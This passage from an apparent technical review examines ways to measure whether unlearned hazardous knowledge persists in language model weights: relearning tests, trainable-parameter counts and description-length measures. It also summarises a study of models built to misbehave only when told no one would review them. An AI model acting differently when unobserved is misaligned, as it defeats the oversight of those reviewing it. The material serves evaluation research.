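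A model's other abilities can also collapse during retraining. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrained models on five forgotten samples. One model treated with SCRUB recovered the forgotten knowledge within four or five epochs but scored 0% on everything it should have kept. A classifier that gave every input the forgotten label would get the same result.

The ability score should cover neighbouring subjects as well as general ones. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measured how unlearning with RMU changed perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, but stayed the same on Wikipedia articles. A test of general ability could miss the damage to neighbouring subjects, and repairing that damage would then look like recovering hazardous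 knowledge.

Finally, the tester should use both free-form and multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues found that retraining an RMU model easily restored its multiple-choice accuracy but not its ability to complete sentences. Lucky guesses are rare on free-form questions, but these questions can miss knowledge that a damaged model cannot put into words.

### Presence without quantity

With these controls, a high score on V is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. How much was there is harder to say. For random facts with four equally likely options, information theory gives a minimum:

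bits per question ≥ 2 − h(a) − (1 − a) × log₂3,

where a is the accuracy on V and h(a) = −a log₂a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). In the test where Deeb and Roger knew the birthdays were still in the weights, accuracy was 98% before unlearning and 83% after retraining. The formula gives at least 1.83 bits per question before and 1.07 after. By accuracy, 85% of the knowledge came back, but by this count of bits only 59% did. Neither figure is the total, since a birth year chosen from 64 equally likely years holds 6 bits, far more than a four-option question can reveal.

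The result also depends on how well retraining on T restores access to V. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, so a fact that retraining doesn't recover may still be in the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible forgotten knowledge was before retraining. Models with higher scores tended to recover more, with a correlation of 0.33 after controlling for how much they had visibly forgotten and how capable they were. But the scores barely predicted which facts would return.

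The test works least well for skills, because they don't divide neatly into independent sets the way birth years do. Practice on one coding problem, for example, helps with the next. Deeb and Roger therefore limit their method to facts, which leaves out capabilities such as troubleshooting an experiment.

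## Counting the trainable parameters needed: intrinsic dimension

Besides holding some facts back, a tester can limit how much of the model retraining can change. If a model with billions of weights regains a capability when the tester adjusts only a hundred numbers, those numbers can't have supplied much of the capability.

### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of count to compare the difficulty of learning problems. Its first example is a toy problem with 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100, where each group has to add up to a given total. The problem has an intrinsic dimension of 10 because there are only ten conditions to meet. The numbers can still vary in 990 independent ways while meeting all ten.

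Nobody can list the conditions that a neural network's weights have to meet. The researchers therefore restricted training to a small random subspace of the weights and enlarged it until training worked:

weights = starting weights + P z.

Here z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that converts them into changes to the full set of weights. All entries of z start at zero, so training begins at the starting weights. The tester trains only z, repeats this with larger values of d, and records d90, the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of a fully trained network. A target of 100% gave unstable results because tiny differences in accuracy greatly changed the smallest d that reached it.

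A network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits had a d90 of about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied 24-fold but d90 varied only 1.33-fold, so d90 seemed to depend much more on the problem than on network size.

Those networks started from random weights, whereas Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only about 200 trainable numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its d90 on six tasks as pretraining went on. The d90 fell steadily and stayed higher for the harder tasks.

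A measure of remaining knowledge should behave like this, giving a lower count for a model that has learned more. But pretraining improves a model's general language ability as well as its knowledge of any one subject, so the experiment doesn't show that learning more virology alone would lower the count.

### Eliciting a capability with very few parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, used the count to study elicitation directly. They trained randomly chosen parameters and measured

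gap recovered = (score with d trained parameters − untrained score) ÷ (fully fine-tuned score − untrained score).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model families and model sizes. The researchers describe their counts as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. They suggest that the relationship could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

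The shape of the curve makes the choice of target important. Suppose the recovered share is logistic in the logarithm of d, with 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Recovering 80% of the gap then takes about 900 parameters, and recovering 99% takes about 130,000. A tester who reports a single count therefore has to state the share it refers to.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions in which each of the model's weight matrices acts most strongly, then trains a few numbers that adjust the matrices along those directions. Many matrices can share the same numbers. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

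The gain from training the 13 parameters is less clear. The paper's text gives the untrained score as 76%, but its table of results gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model, so the gain may have been under 4 points. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, the score was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all of them.

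These results depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, 13 parameters brought it to only 83% on GSM8K. Across their experiments, imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model imitating written solutions absorbs many irrelevant details, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task.

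They theorize that so few parameters suffice because the model already holds the knowledge and training changes only its style, perhaps by making it write longer answers. Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining, needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. This also supports the idea that earlier learning matters.

### From parameters to bits

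A count of parameters becomes a program length once the tester adds up what someone would need to store:

C(T, d* | θ) ≤ d × b + log₂k + bits for the code.

Here d* is the target score, d is the number of trained parameters, b is the number of bits used to store each one, and k is the number of random seeds the tester tried. The program can store a seed instead of P, because a seed is a short number from which a computer can regenerate P.

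At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Donoway and colleagues' 100 parameters would take up 200 bytes, and 10,000 would take up 20 kilobytes. The size of the code also matters, especially for the smallest updates. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' script for prompts was many times the size of the 13 parameters.

The middle term is there because choosing the best seed also puts information into the model. Suppose a test has ten four-option questions, and so about a million possible answer keys. A tester who tries about a million seeds will probably find one that answers everything correctly by luck. Recording that seed takes 20 bits, the same as recording the answers. In ordinary use the term is small, since choosing the best of 1,000 seeds adds only 10 bits. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues also found that lucky projections did little better than unlucky ones.

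But selecting among random weight changes can also be the whole update. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola add random noise to a pretrained model's weights many times, keep the versions that score best, and let them vote on each answer. For large models, this performs competitively with standard post-training without training any parameters. The update would therefore count as zero parameters, even though choosing 20 versions out of 300 takes about 103 bits.

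Selection can also mislead the tester about what the model gained. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on 18 models, keeping the best 20 of 300 noisy versions of each. On average, only a fifth of the chosen versions still improved performance on new GSM8K problems. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar or larger gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding random amounts to the model's output scores before selecting and voting. They attribute the original gains to varied answers, selection and voting rather than to specialist models hidden near the pretrained weights.

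### The answer-key check

A small number of parameters can store the answers to much of a test. The answer key to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions contains at most 2,546 bits, at two bits per question, and would fit into 160 parameters of 16 bits each. If a model answers every question correctly after a tester has trained 160 parameters on those same questions, it may have known no biology before the training.

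A lower accuracy target needs even fewer parameters. The formula used earlier for held-out tests with four-option questions gives about 0.4 bits per question for 60% accuracy, or roughly 500 bits in all. Those bits fit into 32 parameters, and cues in the answer options further reduce the number of bits needed.

Training rarely stores information so efficiently. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues assigned random labels to 50,000 images of digits and trained networks to memorise the labels. The networks needed 190,000 trainable parameters, or 3.8 per label. At 32 bits per parameter, that is about 120 bits for each label, which contains only 3.3 bits of information. With 5,000 images, the networks needed 18 parameters per label. At that rate, memorising WMDP's biology answers would take about 23,000 parameters.

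Those networks had to learn to tell the images apart from scratch, though, and a pretrained language model may memorise much more efficiently. Morris and colleagues' result for imitation training suggests otherwise, since models with fewer than 100 trained parameters barely improved even on the problems they were trained on. Still, it is unsafe to assume that memorisation will be this inefficient. The answer-key check gives the smallest number of parameters that could hold the answer key, and only a count below that number rules out a stored key by size alone.

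A held-out relearning test avoids the problem no matter how many parameters the tester trains, as long as the tester uses a third set of questions to choose the seed and learning rate.

When the test uses held-out facts, a small d is no longer needed to argue that the model had stored the knowledge. It still helps rule out other explanations, such as that retraining taught the model a general subject that makes the held-out answers easier to guess. By training a few dozen parameters, a model could perhaps learn to use the answer format, but it could hardly learn a course's worth of virology.

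### How much the count depends on the tester

The data of Aghajanyan and colleagues show how easily the choice of projection can change the result. They used two versions of P, one of which also trained a separate scaling factor for each layer. These are their d90 values on the paraphrase task, with BERT-Large's savings ratio calculated as though BERT-Base were its reference:

| Projection | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | Savings ratio of BERT-Large |
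|---|---|---|---|
| With layer scaling | 1,608 | 1,037 | 36% |
| Without layer scaling | 1,861 | 2,493 | −34% |

The larger model needs fewer trainable parameters than the smaller one with one projection method and more with the other, although its weights are the same in both cases. Because the choice of projection can reverse the comparison, the parameter count can't measure the knowledge in a model unless testers agree on a projection in advance.

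Carefully chosen directions can lower the count much further. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took its subspace from the path the weights had followed in ordinary training, and reduced the count by about a factor of ten. In the extreme case for an unlearned model, a tester who has the original weights uses the developer's edit as the only column of P, and a single parameter, set to −1, undoes the edit completely. But P is then no longer random, so a program would have to store the edit too, which can take many megabytes. Parameter counts are therefore comparable only if P can be described in very few bits.

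The d90 also depends on the optimiser and the target. In the digit experiments, Adam generally gave a higher d90 than plain gradient descent because it trained the full networks to a higher score, which raised the 90% target. For unlearned models, a target set relative to each model's own score could be badly misleading. If unlearning damaged a model so much that full retraining got it to only 27% on four-option questions, the 90% target would be 24.3%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so d90 would be zero and the model would appear to need no retraining. The target therefore has to be a fixed score, the same for every model.

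A low count also isn't specific to hazardous knowledge. Any skill close to what a model already does well should need few parameters, so the count, like the number of training steps, needs to be compared with that of a model that was never taught the knowledge.

Recovery can also be faster when fewer parameters are trained. Yoon and colleagues retrained models whose developers had made them forget knowledge by changing all the weights. Training small adapters, using a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), brought the knowledge back faster than retraining every weight did. The number of trainable parameters and the speed of recovery can therefore give different impressions of how easy a model's knowledge is to recover.

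### How unlearning could raise the count without erasing anything

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of weights that solve the task. The paper proves that stretching or rotating the space of weights doesn't change this value. A developer who stored some numbers at ten times their size, as in the earlier example of slowed gradient descent, therefore wouldn't change the exact intrinsic dimension.

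The exact value can't be used to detect stored knowledge either. The definition positions the plane at random, because networks usually start from random weights. The value therefore depends on the task and the network's design, which are the same for an unlearned model and its never-taught reference. Any difference between their measured counts must come from where the training starts and how well it searches.

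The number of trainable parameters needed also depends on the starting point, which a developer can change. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) found that training in a random subspace almost always fails when the subspace's dimension, d, is below a sharp threshold and almost always succeeds when it is above. The threshold is lower when the starting loss is lower. Many unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set, so they might raise the threshold even if they erase no knowledge.

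A simplified picture shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose only 10,000 directions in the space of weights matter for a task, and the model succeeds whenever its weights lie within a distance of 1 from some ideal point in those directions. Let R be the distance at which it starts. A random subspace with d dimensions can remove about d/10,000 of the squared distance on average, so the model can succeed when

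R² × (1 − d/10,000) ≤ 1, which gives d ≥ 10,000 × (1 − 1/R²).

If R is 1.001, about 20 trainable parameters are enough. At 1.01 the model needs about 200, and at 2 it needs 7,500. Moving the weights away by less than 1% of the original distance can therefore multiply the count by ten, whether or not the move removes any knowledge. The solution set of a real network is not a ball, and an edit that moved the weights only in directions that don't matter would not raise the count. Still, unlearning methods differ greatly in how far they move the weights. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, selective pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, moved a model with 1 billion parameters more than 150 times as far as RMU did.

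So the count can rise because the developer erased the knowledge or hid it, or simply because the weights moved. A high count is weak evidence of removal unless the tester can tell which of these happened.

### The closest experiment

No published study appears to have measured the intrinsic dimension of an unlearned model. Relearning tests generally keep the number of trainable parameters fixed. Das and Roy, for example, used the same LoRA adapter size for every method they compared, so they measured recovery at only one parameter count for each model.

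The closest work is on hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses. For example, one copy ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Using ten kinds of prompt attack, the researchers couldn't tell these models from controls that lacked the hidden behaviour. They then trained a random fraction of the parameters for 100 steps on open examples of each behaviour.

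For most behaviours, training 3–10% of the parameters most clearly separated models that already had the behaviour from their controls. The models that had it picked it up quickly, and the controls did not. With too few trainable parameters neither learned it, and with too many both did, so a relearning test that trains every weight could miss a difference that shows up at an intermediate number. The method also separated seven models built by other researchers from the model they were based on.

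Unlike a test of unlearning, the experiment by Kane and colleagues measured behaviours that their models were capable of but rarely showed. Training Gemma-3-27B to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25% of the adapter's parameters, although the model could presumably already use Greek. The count was high because the model was unlikely to answer in Greek without training, and unlearning could similarly make a model unlikely to use knowledge it still has. Even 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters could store WMDP's answer key many times over, since adapters on models of this size usually have millions of parameters. The evidence comes from the comparison with controls, and the researchers haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

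### An experiment that would settle it

Harmless invented facts would suit the missing experiment best, because the tester would know exactly how much information the model had learned. The tester would need five models:

| Model | Holds the facts? | Weights moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | Yes | No |
| Never-taught reference | No | No |
| Original after unlearning | Unknown | Yes |
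| Reference after the same unlearning | No | Yes |
| Original with random noise as large as the unlearning edit | Probably most of them | Yes |

For each model, the tester would train on one set of facts while varying d from 1 to about a million. At each size, the tester would try several random projections and search separately for the best learning rate. Scores on the training facts would give a savings ratio, since even the never-taught reference model can learn those facts if d is large enough. Scores on held-out facts would show whether training had recovered knowledge that it couldn't have taught. Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 planted facts would test whether the measurement rises with the amount of knowledge stored.

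Suppose the original model needs 100 parameters to reach the target on the training facts, the never-taught reference needs 50,000, and the unlearned model needs 5,000. The savings ratio is 90%. If the noisy original also needs 5,000, the fiftyfold rise after unlearning may come entirely from moving the weights. If the noisy original still needs about 100, unlearning has done something more specific, and the held-out facts can help show whether it hid the knowledge or removed it. Putting the reference through the same unlearning would show how much the procedure slows the learning of facts the model was never taught.

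One more control would test the measure where it is weakest, on a model like the one Deeb and Roger built, which still held the supposedly forgotten birthdays in layers that unlearning hadn't changed. If recovering the birthdays took as many trainable parameters in this model as in one that had never seen them, a high count could not show that unlearning had removed anything.

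## Counting bits along the learning curve

A trainable parameter can take in anywhere from a tiny fraction of a bit to many bits, so a parameter count is only a rough guide to how much information retraining adds to a model. A tester can instead count the information in the training answers. The model's prediction for each new answer determines how many bits are needed to encode it. Adding up these bits over a training run gives a recovery cost.

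### Sending answers to someone with the same model

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. An efficient code uses short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers, and the ideal length for the right answer is

length in bits = −log₂(probability the model gives to the right answer).

If the model gives the right option of a four-option question a probability of 25%, encoding the answer takes 2 bits. At 50% it takes 1 bit, and at 97% it takes less than a twentieth of a bit. Cross-entropy loss, the error that language-model training normally reduces, is calculated the same way. A model's loss on a question is therefore the length of the message needed to tell the answer to someone who has the same model.

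Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, extend this to a whole training run. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and agree beforehand on every detail of the training. Then:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's prediction and sends it.
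2. Bob decodes it, which he can do because his copy makes the same prediction.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next question.

At the end, Bob has every answer and the same trained model as Alice, although Alice never sent any weights. They can also keep training on the same answers without sending anything more. This scheme is a prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". The total length of Alice's messages is

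MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ,

where n is the number of questions and ℓᵢ is the model's loss on question i just before it trains on that question. MDL stands for minimum description length. The name is slightly misleading, because another training procedure might give a shorter total.

Researchers usually encode a whole block of answers with the same model before updating it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that the exact calculation would require retraining a model from scratch for every new example.

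Bob already has the questions, so the total leaves out anything the model learns from their wording. A self-contained program that retrained the model would also have to include the questions, which would make it longer.

### Subtracting what stays unpredictable

MDL keeps growing as the tester adds questions, because even a well-trained model can't predict every answer perfectly, and this growth can reverse a comparison. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input, including features from a network trained on digits and features from a network trained on photographs. With 60 training images, the digit features had the lower MDL, at 94 nats compared with 123 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With about 32,000 images, the photograph features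 had the lower MDL, at 2,165 nats compared with 4,898.

Whitney and colleagues solve this by subtracting a fixed target loss, L*, for every question. The result is the surplus description length:

SDL = MDL − n × L*.

In the version they recommend for practical use, the sum counts only the loss above the target and stops once the model reaches it. They describe SDL as the information needed to re-create a model with the target loss. The model must be able to reach the target, or the sum never stops growing. For an unlearned model, the original model's loss before unlearning would be a natural choice of target.

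A tester may not know what loss is achievable, or may run out of questions before the model gets there. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss the model actually ends up with, which gives the excess description length:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test,

where L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions from the same source. If we plot loss against the number of questions, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the generally useful information that the model has absorbed from the training answers.

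The two measures differ by

SDL − EDL = n × (L_test − L*).

Donoway and colleagues prove that this difference, divided by n, shrinks to zero as the dataset grows if training eventually finds the best model and L* is that model's loss. The total difference can still grow. For example, if the final loss is 1/√n bits above the target, the total difference is about 22 bits for 500 questions and 1,000 bits for a million.

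### When EDL can be negative

Donoway and colleagues also prove that EDL is never negative on average, assuming that the training and test questions are drawn independently from the same source and that each training update, on average, doesn't raise the model's loss on new questions. A high learning rate or training for too long on too little data can break the second assumption. Relearning tests may well break it, because they often make many passes over a few hundred examples. When it fails, the final model predicts new answers worse than earlier versions did, and EDL can fall below zero.

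The proof leads to a simple formula for the average value:

expected EDL = n × (mean loss during training − final loss).

Both losses are for new questions, and the mean covers every version of the model that Alice uses to encode an answer. Under the second assumption, the mean can't be higher than the starting loss, so EDL per question is at most the total fall in loss. Donoway and colleagues' formula therefore makes EDL a lower bound on the improvement, though they describe it as an upper bound. For example, a model whose loss drops almost at once can improve a great deal with very little EDL.

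### Three models on the same questions

Suppose a tester trains three models on 500 four-option questions in five blocks of 100, updating each model after every block. The questions draw on a shared pool of facts, so learning from some helps with others. The original model's loss before unlearning was 0.7 bits per question. Model A went through unlearning on the subject but still has the knowledge, model B was never taught it, and model C is too damaged to learn anything.

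| Model | Loss in each block (bits per question) | Final loss | MDL | EDL | SDL, target 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suppressed | 2.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 490 | 140 | 140 |
| B, never taught | 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1 | 1.0 | 810 | 310 | at least 460 |
| C, learns nothing | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 0 | at least 650 |

For model A, the messages take 100 × (2.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 490 bits. The final model would need 500 × 0.7 = 350 bits for the same number of new answers, so EDL is 490 − 350 = 140 bits.

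EDL is lower for A than for B, as a recovery cost should be, but it is lowest for C, at zero. With B as the never-taught reference, a savings ratio based on EDL would be 55% for A and 100% for C, which would wrongly imply that C, the broken model, had kept all the knowledge. The original model, which would have a loss of 0.7 in every block, also has an EDL of zero. A low EDL can therefore mean either that the model already showed the knowledge or that it learned nothing.

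Using the same target loss for every model removes the confusion. Models B and C haven't reached 0.7 after 500 questions, so their SDL figures are only lower bounds. These bounds put A's savings ratio at 70% or more. If C never learns, its SDL rises by 1.3 bits with every further question. But the tester can't be sure that C will end up with a higher SDL than B, because both figures may still rise.

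The tester could also calculate EDL at each stage of training, using the loss in the next block as the final loss:

| Questions used | EDL per question, model A | EDL per question, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

After 300 questions, models A and B both have a total EDL of 140 bits, so a tester who stopped there couldn't tell them apart by their totals. But EDL per question falls from the start for model A, rises until about 400 questions for model B, and stays at zero for model C. The shape of the curve could therefore help a tester who has no never-taught reference.

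### Learning a subject one fact at a time

Donoway and colleagues explain the rising curve with a toy model. A subject consists of K facts, each question draws on one of them at random, and the model knows a fact once it has met it in training. Knowing a fact lowers the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. After n questions, the expected total is

EDL = KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

If a model is learning 1,000 facts worth 2 bits each, EDL is only about 9 bits after 100 questions, because the model has learned too few facts to do much better on new questions. EDL per question peaks at 0.6 bits after about 1,790 questions, when 83% of the facts have appeared. After that, more and more questions repeat facts the model has already learned, and total EDL levels off at 2,000 bits.

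In this toy model, the final EDL equals the information in the facts that were missing at the start. If an unlearned model still answered questions about 900 of the 1,000 facts correctly at the start, its EDL would level off at 200 bits, giving a savings ratio of 90%. A measure of remaining knowledge should behave this way, but the tester needs several questions per fact to observe this.

EDL also gives little weight to rare facts. If hazardous questions make up 2% of a test and training lowers a model's loss on each of them by 2 bits, its average loss falls by only 0.04 bits per question. The test therefore has to concentrate on the hazardous material.

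### Random answers and independent facts

In a second toy model, the answers are random. A model can memorise them all in training, but that doesn't help with new questions, so EDL is zero on average. Donoway and colleagues suggest using this as a check, because a model with clearly positive EDL must have found some general pattern in the data.

Random answers matter for unlearning because many facts are effectively random, such as the invented birth years in Deeb and Roger's held-out relearning test. A model that has never seen these years can memorise hundreds of them and still only guess at the rest, so its EDL is zero. A model that still stores them may recover the held-out years during retraining, which gives a positive EDL.

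When the facts are independent, a positive EDL points to knowledge that was already in the weights, and teaching the model new facts gives an EDL of zero. The opposite was true in the worked example, where teaching gave the higher EDL because the questions shared a pool of facts. A tester therefore has to know how much the test questions overlap with the training questions before interpreting the result.

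Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, criticise EDL for depending on a test set, so it doesn't measure the trained model's complexity from the training data alone. They subtract the final model's loss on the training answers instead, and call the result the prequential regret. If a model memorises 500 random four-option answers perfectly, the regret is 1,000 bits, while EDL is zero. Regret therefore counts individual facts that training puts into a model, even when they don't help with anything else.

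Yang and colleagues prove that when a model fits its training answers almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, under a code suited to the training procedure. In their image-classification experiments, regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test performance. For a subject made up of arbitrary facts, regret may be a better measure than EDL of how much a never-taught model has to learn.

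### What a single example can do

Elicitation sometimes needs very few examples. Suppose a model could be following any of 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is yes, the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024, so Alice needs 10 bits to send it. That answer rules out every other rule, and the model can apply the remaining one to all later questions.

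Donoway and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why a little fine-tuning can bring out a broad capability that the model already has. The same could happen after unlearning. If the facts are intact and the model has only learned to respond differently to questions about them, a few examples might be enough to undo that change.

They overstate the case, though, when they say that an answer's mutual information with the rule can exceed the answer's entropy. Mutual information is an average over the possible answers. In this example, a "no" would have ruled out only one of the 1,024 rules, and the average is about 0.01 bits. A single answer can carry many bits only when the model gave it a very low probability, and Alice's message is then correspondingly long.

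Learning the answer format can also make teaching look like elicitation. A model that has to reply "The answer is X" learns the fixed words quickly, so the loss drops steeply over the first few examples. EDL per question then starts high and falls, as it does in elicitation, even if the model had never been taught the subject before. It may rise later as the model learns the subject, but a tester with a small dataset wouldn't see that.

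To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. Counting only the answer is safer for an unlearned model, since training on the format can revive forgotten knowledge.

### Evidence from models with known histories

*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether EDL can distinguish elicitation from teaching in real language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a capability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

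Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching, the same patterns as for models A and B. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

These comparisons don't prove that prior knowledge causes the difference, since tasks that models already know may also be easier to learn. To test this, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, then measured how much information it needed for a task that used the skill. Teaching the skill first cut that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

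If we use the model without the extra skill as the never-taught reference, a reduction of that size is a savings ratio of 90–99%. This is good evidence that the number of bits needed to recover a skill depends on what the model already knows. But nobody had tried to hide the skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure would still work after unlearning.

The researchers also compared small adapters with full fine-tuning. Adapters did noticeably worse once EDL per trainable parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching.

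Under these thresholds, teaching a task and eliciting it can require the same number of trainable parameters, even when elicitation takes far less information. Suppose teaching takes 10,000 bits and elicitation takes 100. Teaching at 1 bit per parameter then needs about 10,000 trainable parameters, and so does elicitation at 0.01 bits per parameter.

Limited adapter capacity probably doesn't explain the low threshold for elicitation. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that adapters can memorise a couple of bits per trainable parameter, at least ten times the elicitation threshold. Donoway and colleagues don't have a theoretical explanation for the thresholds.

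### Slow training, large blocks and wrong answers

EDL depends on both the model and the training algorithm. In an example from Donoway and colleagues, cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the model improve more slowly, so Alice has to send more of the answers while the loss is still high, and MDL goes up. They consider this a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures learn, and advise using the same procedure for every comparison. But an unlearned model and its reference still need separate searches for the settings that give each its lowest SDL.

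Counting bits has one clear advantage over counting training steps, because a developer who only slowed down training would raise the number of steps but not the number of bits. Alice and Bob can train on old answers as often as they like without sending anything. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, Alice and Bob run the whole training procedure on all the answers so far before encoding the next block. A model that needs 1,000 passes then takes no more bits than one that needs ten, as long as both end up making equally good predictions.

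That protection is weaker in Donoway and colleagues' version, which updates the model once per batch and counts the loss during the first pass. In both versions, it fails against a defence that makes the model learn less from each example, no matter how many times the model trains on that example.

The size of the blocks can greatly change the results, even when the model and the questions stay the same. In the worked example, 130 of model A's 140 bits come from the first block, because the tester didn't update the model until it had answered 100 questions. Suppose ten questions are enough to bring A's loss down to 0.8. If the tester updates the model at that point, SDL falls from 140 bits to 32, and A's savings ratio rises from at least 70% to about 93%.

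A similar problem arises when unlearning makes a model confidently wrong. Guessing evenly between four options takes 2 bits per question, but giving the right option a probability of 1 in 64 takes 6 bits. If model A started at 6 bits per question, its SDL would be 540 bits with blocks of 100, well above the 460 bits for the never-taught model. With an update after ten questions, its SDL would be only 72 bits. A developer could therefore make the knowledge seem harder to recover by training the model to prefer wrong answers, though small early blocks limit this effect.

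Chance also affects the result. If the loss varies by about 1 bit from question to question, the MDL of 500 questions has a standard deviation of about 22 bits. Estimating the final loss from 500 test questions adds the same amount of variance, so the standard deviation of EDL is about 32 bits. The gap between 140 and 310 in the worked example is much larger than that, but a gap of 30 bits could easily be due to chance. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs, especially for small datasets.

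Even a careful measurement will probably overstate how much information the model took in. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from a tighter code in which a second model guides the training. If the unlearned model and the reference are overestimated by the same factor, the savings ratio stays the same, but this isn't guaranteed.

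EDL measures how much better a model has become at predicting answers, whether through understanding, memorisation or some statistical regularity in the questions. Donoway and colleagues don't claim that it measures knowledge. A model can understand a subject deeply and have a low EDL if it already showed that understanding before training. Their framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from given answers, and would need further work to cover reinforcement learning.

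### No bit counts yet for unlearned models

No published study appears to have measured EDL or SDL on an unlearned model. Some researchers compare relearning curves in other units. *Learning with Unlearning*, for example, uses accuracy. Tran and Woo measure an area much like SDL, but it adds up errors over repeated passes through the same data. In a prequential code, only the first pass would count.

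*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures information without retraining. It estimates how much information about a sensitive attribute is common to the internal activations of the original and unlearned models.

The matched models that O'Brien and colleagues released would make a first measurement possible. A tester could train a filtered model and an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model on the same proxy questions, using the unfiltered model's loss before unlearning as the target for both. If half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions went into the training run and the loss varied by 1 bit per question, each SDL would have a standard deviation of about 25 bits. The filtered model's SDL could be several hundred bits, so the test could detect unlearning that left most of the knowledge in place, but it would be much less useful for distinguishing 5% savings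 from none.

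## What description-length probes of the internals show about removal

Counting bits along a learning curve requires retraining the model, which may change what the tester wants to measure. A probe avoids this problem because the model's weights stay frozen. It is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the right answer to a question, from the model's activations. If a simple probe can predict the answers from an unlearned model's activations, some of the knowledge has probably survived. Linear probes of this kind barely beat chance on Li and colleagues' unlearned models.

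### Why accuracy isn't enough

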